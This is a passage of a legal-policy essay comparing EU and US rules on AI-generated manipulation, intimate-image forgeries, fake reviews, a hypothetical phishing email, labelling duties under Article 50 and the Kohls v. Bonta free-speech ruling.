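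Article 5's ban on manipulation depends on both the source and the effect, since it applies only to AI systems and requires harm or a likelihood of harm. It would not cover a human con artist who used the same techniques to do the same damage, though fraud law probably would. The ban is also hard to use, because a regulator has to show that the technique seriously impaired somebody's ability to make an informed decision, that it led or was meant to lead to a different decision, and that significant harm followed or was likely. Finding a manipulative tactic is not enough, and the Google DeepMind study suggests that using more tactics doesn't always increase influence.

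The FTC's rule on reviews prohibits a restaurant from posting fifty bad reviews of a rival under invented names, because the reviewers don't exist. This applies whether a chatbot or a person wrote the reviews. A diner who uses a chatbot to edit an honest complaint doesn't break the rule. The FTC still has to find out who posted the fake reviews, which the text alone may not reveal.

Sexual images contain no request to the viewer, so these laws depend on consent instead. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers both real photographs leaked by a former partner and forgeries made with AI or ordinary editing software. A forgery counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image, which excludes crude fakes even if they humiliate someone. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The short deadline helps victims, but it also gives cautious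 platforms a reason to delete images before checking the complaint.

The EU has instead addressed the same harm by controlling the tools. In 2026 it added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives 2 December 2026 as the date the new provisions began to apply.

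A company breaks the first ban if it sells a tool intended to make such images, or if its tool can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without much technical effort and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A user breaks the ban by using an AI system to make them. Edits that do not expose more of the person's body are exempt.

Neither new ban applies to a leaked photograph, since no AI system made it. Restricting the bans to AI makes sense, because they target the tools that make such images. The US law covers the published image whatever its source but does not stop a company from selling such a tool, so a victim would be better off with both kinds of law.

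### One scam email under two laws

Suppose a scammer emails 10,000 people in the US and the EU, saying their "Paypall" account is suspended and linking to a fake login page. The scammer typed the message in one version, and a chatbot wrote it in the other. The table compares what Article 50 and the US wire fraud law would require in each case, and includes a real company's AI-written suspension notice for contrast.

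| Message | Article 50 | Wire fraud law |
|---|---|---|
| Scam written by a person | No duty | A crime |
| Scam written by AI | The AI provider may have to mark the text, but the scammer doesn't have to disclose anything | A crime |
| Genuine notice written by AI | The same as for the AI-written scam | No crime |

The scammer would probably count as a deployer because the scam is a regular source of income. But the disclosure duty for text covers only text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, so it doesn't apply to a private email about one customer's account. The provider's duty to mark the text is broader, but the one-line version of the scam is too short to need a watermark under the code of practice.

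Another part of Article 50 could apply if the scammer set up a chatbot to answer victims' replies. Whoever built the chatbot would have to make sure it told victims they were talking to AI. This might make a victim suspicious, but many real companies also answer customers with chatbots.

Under the wire fraud law, a prosecutor has to prove a scheme to get money or property through a material lie, intent to defraud, and the use of interstate or international electronic communication. The crime is complete even if nobody falls for the email, and the maximum sentence is normally 20 years. None of this depends on who or what drafted the words, and the honest company's notice is not wire fraud because what it says is true.

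Fraud law leads to the right result in all three cases, but usually after the emails are sent. Investigators also have to find the scammer, who may be in a compound abroad, sending mail through hijacked accounts. An AI provider is much easier to reach because it has an address, a product regulators can test and revenue they can fine.

### The case for authorship duties

Article 50 is easier to enforce than a ban on misleading texts would be, which is a good argument for it even though its rules fit the scam email badly. A regulator could ask a chatbot for a thousand texts, run the provider's detector on them and count the marks it finds. To enforce a ban on misleading texts, the regulator would have to examine what each text claimed and whether it was true.

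The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* gives a further reason, which is that people should know when they are dealing with AI or its output so that they can decide how far to trust it. The Commission hopes this will reduce deception, fraud and impersonation. The experiments on labels only partly support that hope, since AI labels also made people doubt true content. But somebody might reasonably want to know that a chatbot is answering their messages even if everything it says is correct.

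Requiring labels on AI-generated posts also gives officials less power over political argument than letting them punish misleading posts, a power they may use first against their critics. This holds only if they apply the labeling requirement evenly. The Oversight Board saw much the same advantage in checking whether a video had been altered rather than whether its message was true.

The duties are less simple in practice, because officials have to decide whether an image would falsely appear authentic, whether an article concerns the public interest and whether an AI tool did more than standard editing. Even a truthful notice can drive readers away. Barata Mir (2025), in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper on the website of a technology trade association, argues that the Article 50 duties should be flexible and go no further than is necessary and proportionate. The association's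 members have an interest in lighter duties, but people who must put notices on their own writing may have a similar complaint.

### The free-speech case against judging effects

The danger of rules about effects became clear in California in 2024. That July, Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advert in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Two months later, the state passed AB 2839, a law against spreading materially deceptive election content close to a vote. It covered digitally created or altered media that would look authentic to a reasonable person and was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances. It applied only if the person spreading the media knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Kohls challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

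Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. In the first ruling, he accepted that the state had a serious interest in protecting elections, but found that the law covered far too much speech, because nearly all criticism of a candidate, including satire and exaggeration, could harm that candidate's chances. He also found that the state had narrower options. People could already sue over defamation or invasion of privacy, and opponents could answer a misleading video with their own speech.

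A ban on fraud also punishes people for the effects they intend, but US courts treat it differently. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. The leading opinion held that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false, but it treated lies told to obtain money or something else of value as a separate matter. The "Paypall" scammer lies to steal a password, while Kohls wanted to change how people saw a candidate, which is the ordinary aim of political speech.

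This is why a law can forbid a deceptive request for money more easily than a deceptive message that only affects beliefs. A post that gives a false voting date falls between the two, because it can cause people to miss the vote. Meta removes false claims about when and where to vote under a separate rule. A law limited to such claims would be easier to defend than AB 2839, because an official can check a polling date without judging anyone's political opinions.

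Requiring a label does not remove the free-speech problem either. AB 2839 allowed parody if it carried a notice in text at least as large as the largest other text in the video. For Kohls's video, that notice would have filled the screen, and Mendez objected that it would drown out the message. A mark in the file's metadata would not have obscured the message, but viewers would not have seen the mark.
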